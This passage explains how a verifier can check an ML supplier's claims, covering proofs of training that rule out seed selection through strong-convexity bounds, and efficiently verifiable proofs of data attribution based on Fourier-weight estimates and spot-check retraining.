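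A proof of training shows only that the supplier ran the computation on the committed data, not that the data were sound or that the model is good. Even with sound data, the supplier can train with many seeds and keep the model it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues tested this with 1,000 seeds in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Up to 13.4 per cent of the predictions that a reference model made with some confidence could be pushed towards the opposite class by choosing the seed, and each model would have had a valid proof. The verifier could choose the seed instead, but the supplier would then have to retrain for each new verifier.

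Tan and colleagues avoid the seed by proving that the weights $w$ are close to the best possible weights $w^*$ for the committed data. Their method requires a strongly convex loss $L$, which has a single lowest point. If the loss includes the usual penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, then

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda},$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient of the loss. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and a gradient of length 0.001, the weights are within 0.004 of the optimum, however the supplier found them. The size of the statement to prove does not depend on the number of training steps. Tan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of linear classifier. The usual loss of a deep network is not convex, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

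### Checking claims about the influence of training data

A supplier may also make claims about how much each training example contributed to a model's outputs, for instance to pay the people who provided the data. Data attribution gives each example a score. The model's output after training on a subset of the data is then predicted by adding the scores of the examples in the subset to a constant and subtracting the scores of the examples left out.

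When applied to a subset of the six examples from the first section, the smallest-threshold rule gives the input 200 the label 1 only if the subset contains neither $(411, 0)$ nor $(305, 0)$. If each example is included with probability one half, the best prediction of this label has the constant 1/4, a score of $-1/4$ for each of these two examples and 0 for the other four. Its mean squared error is 1/16 rather than 0 because a sum of separate scores cannot express the "neither" condition exactly.

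Now suppose the supplier halves both scores to pay the contributors less. The mean squared error rises to 0.094. A contributor could measure this error by retraining on random subsets, but would not know that an error of 0.0625 was achievable. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) use this kind of cheating to argue that the verifier must compare the scores with the best possible ones, as in PAC verification.

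The verifier can estimate the lowest achievable error without finding the best scores. Let $f(x)$ be the output after training on subset $x$, and let $B_k$ be the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of $f$ that involve exactly $k$ examples. For pairs of random subsets $x$ and $x'$ with correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = B_0 + \rho B_1 + \rho^2 B_2 + \dots$$

Measurements at small values of $\rho$ give $B_0$ and $B_1$, and a measurement at $\rho = 1$ gives the total. Subtracting $B_0$ and $B_1$ from the total leaves the error that no set of scores can avoid. An algorithm by Saunshi and colleagues estimates this error to within $\epsilon$ from on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ training runs.

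Karchmer and colleagues shift most of these runs to the supplier with two messages. The verifier sends a list of random subsets and seeds. The supplier trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with its attribution scores. The verifier then retrains the models for a secretly chosen part of the list and rejects if any differs from the supplier's version. This check almost certainly catches a supplier that falsified many models, and falsifying only a few hardly changes the estimate of the lowest error. The verifier compares that estimate with the error of the supplier's scores.

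The verifier needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ training runs, regardless of the size of the data set. The guarantee holds even if the supplier has unlimited computing power. It requires that outputs stay within a fixed range and that the verifier can recognise a correctly retrained model, which again depends on reproducible training. With all constants set to 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the verifier trains about 300 models for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 30,000 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. This is feasible for small models, but a verifier who lacks the resources to train a large model even once cannot use the protocol to check one.
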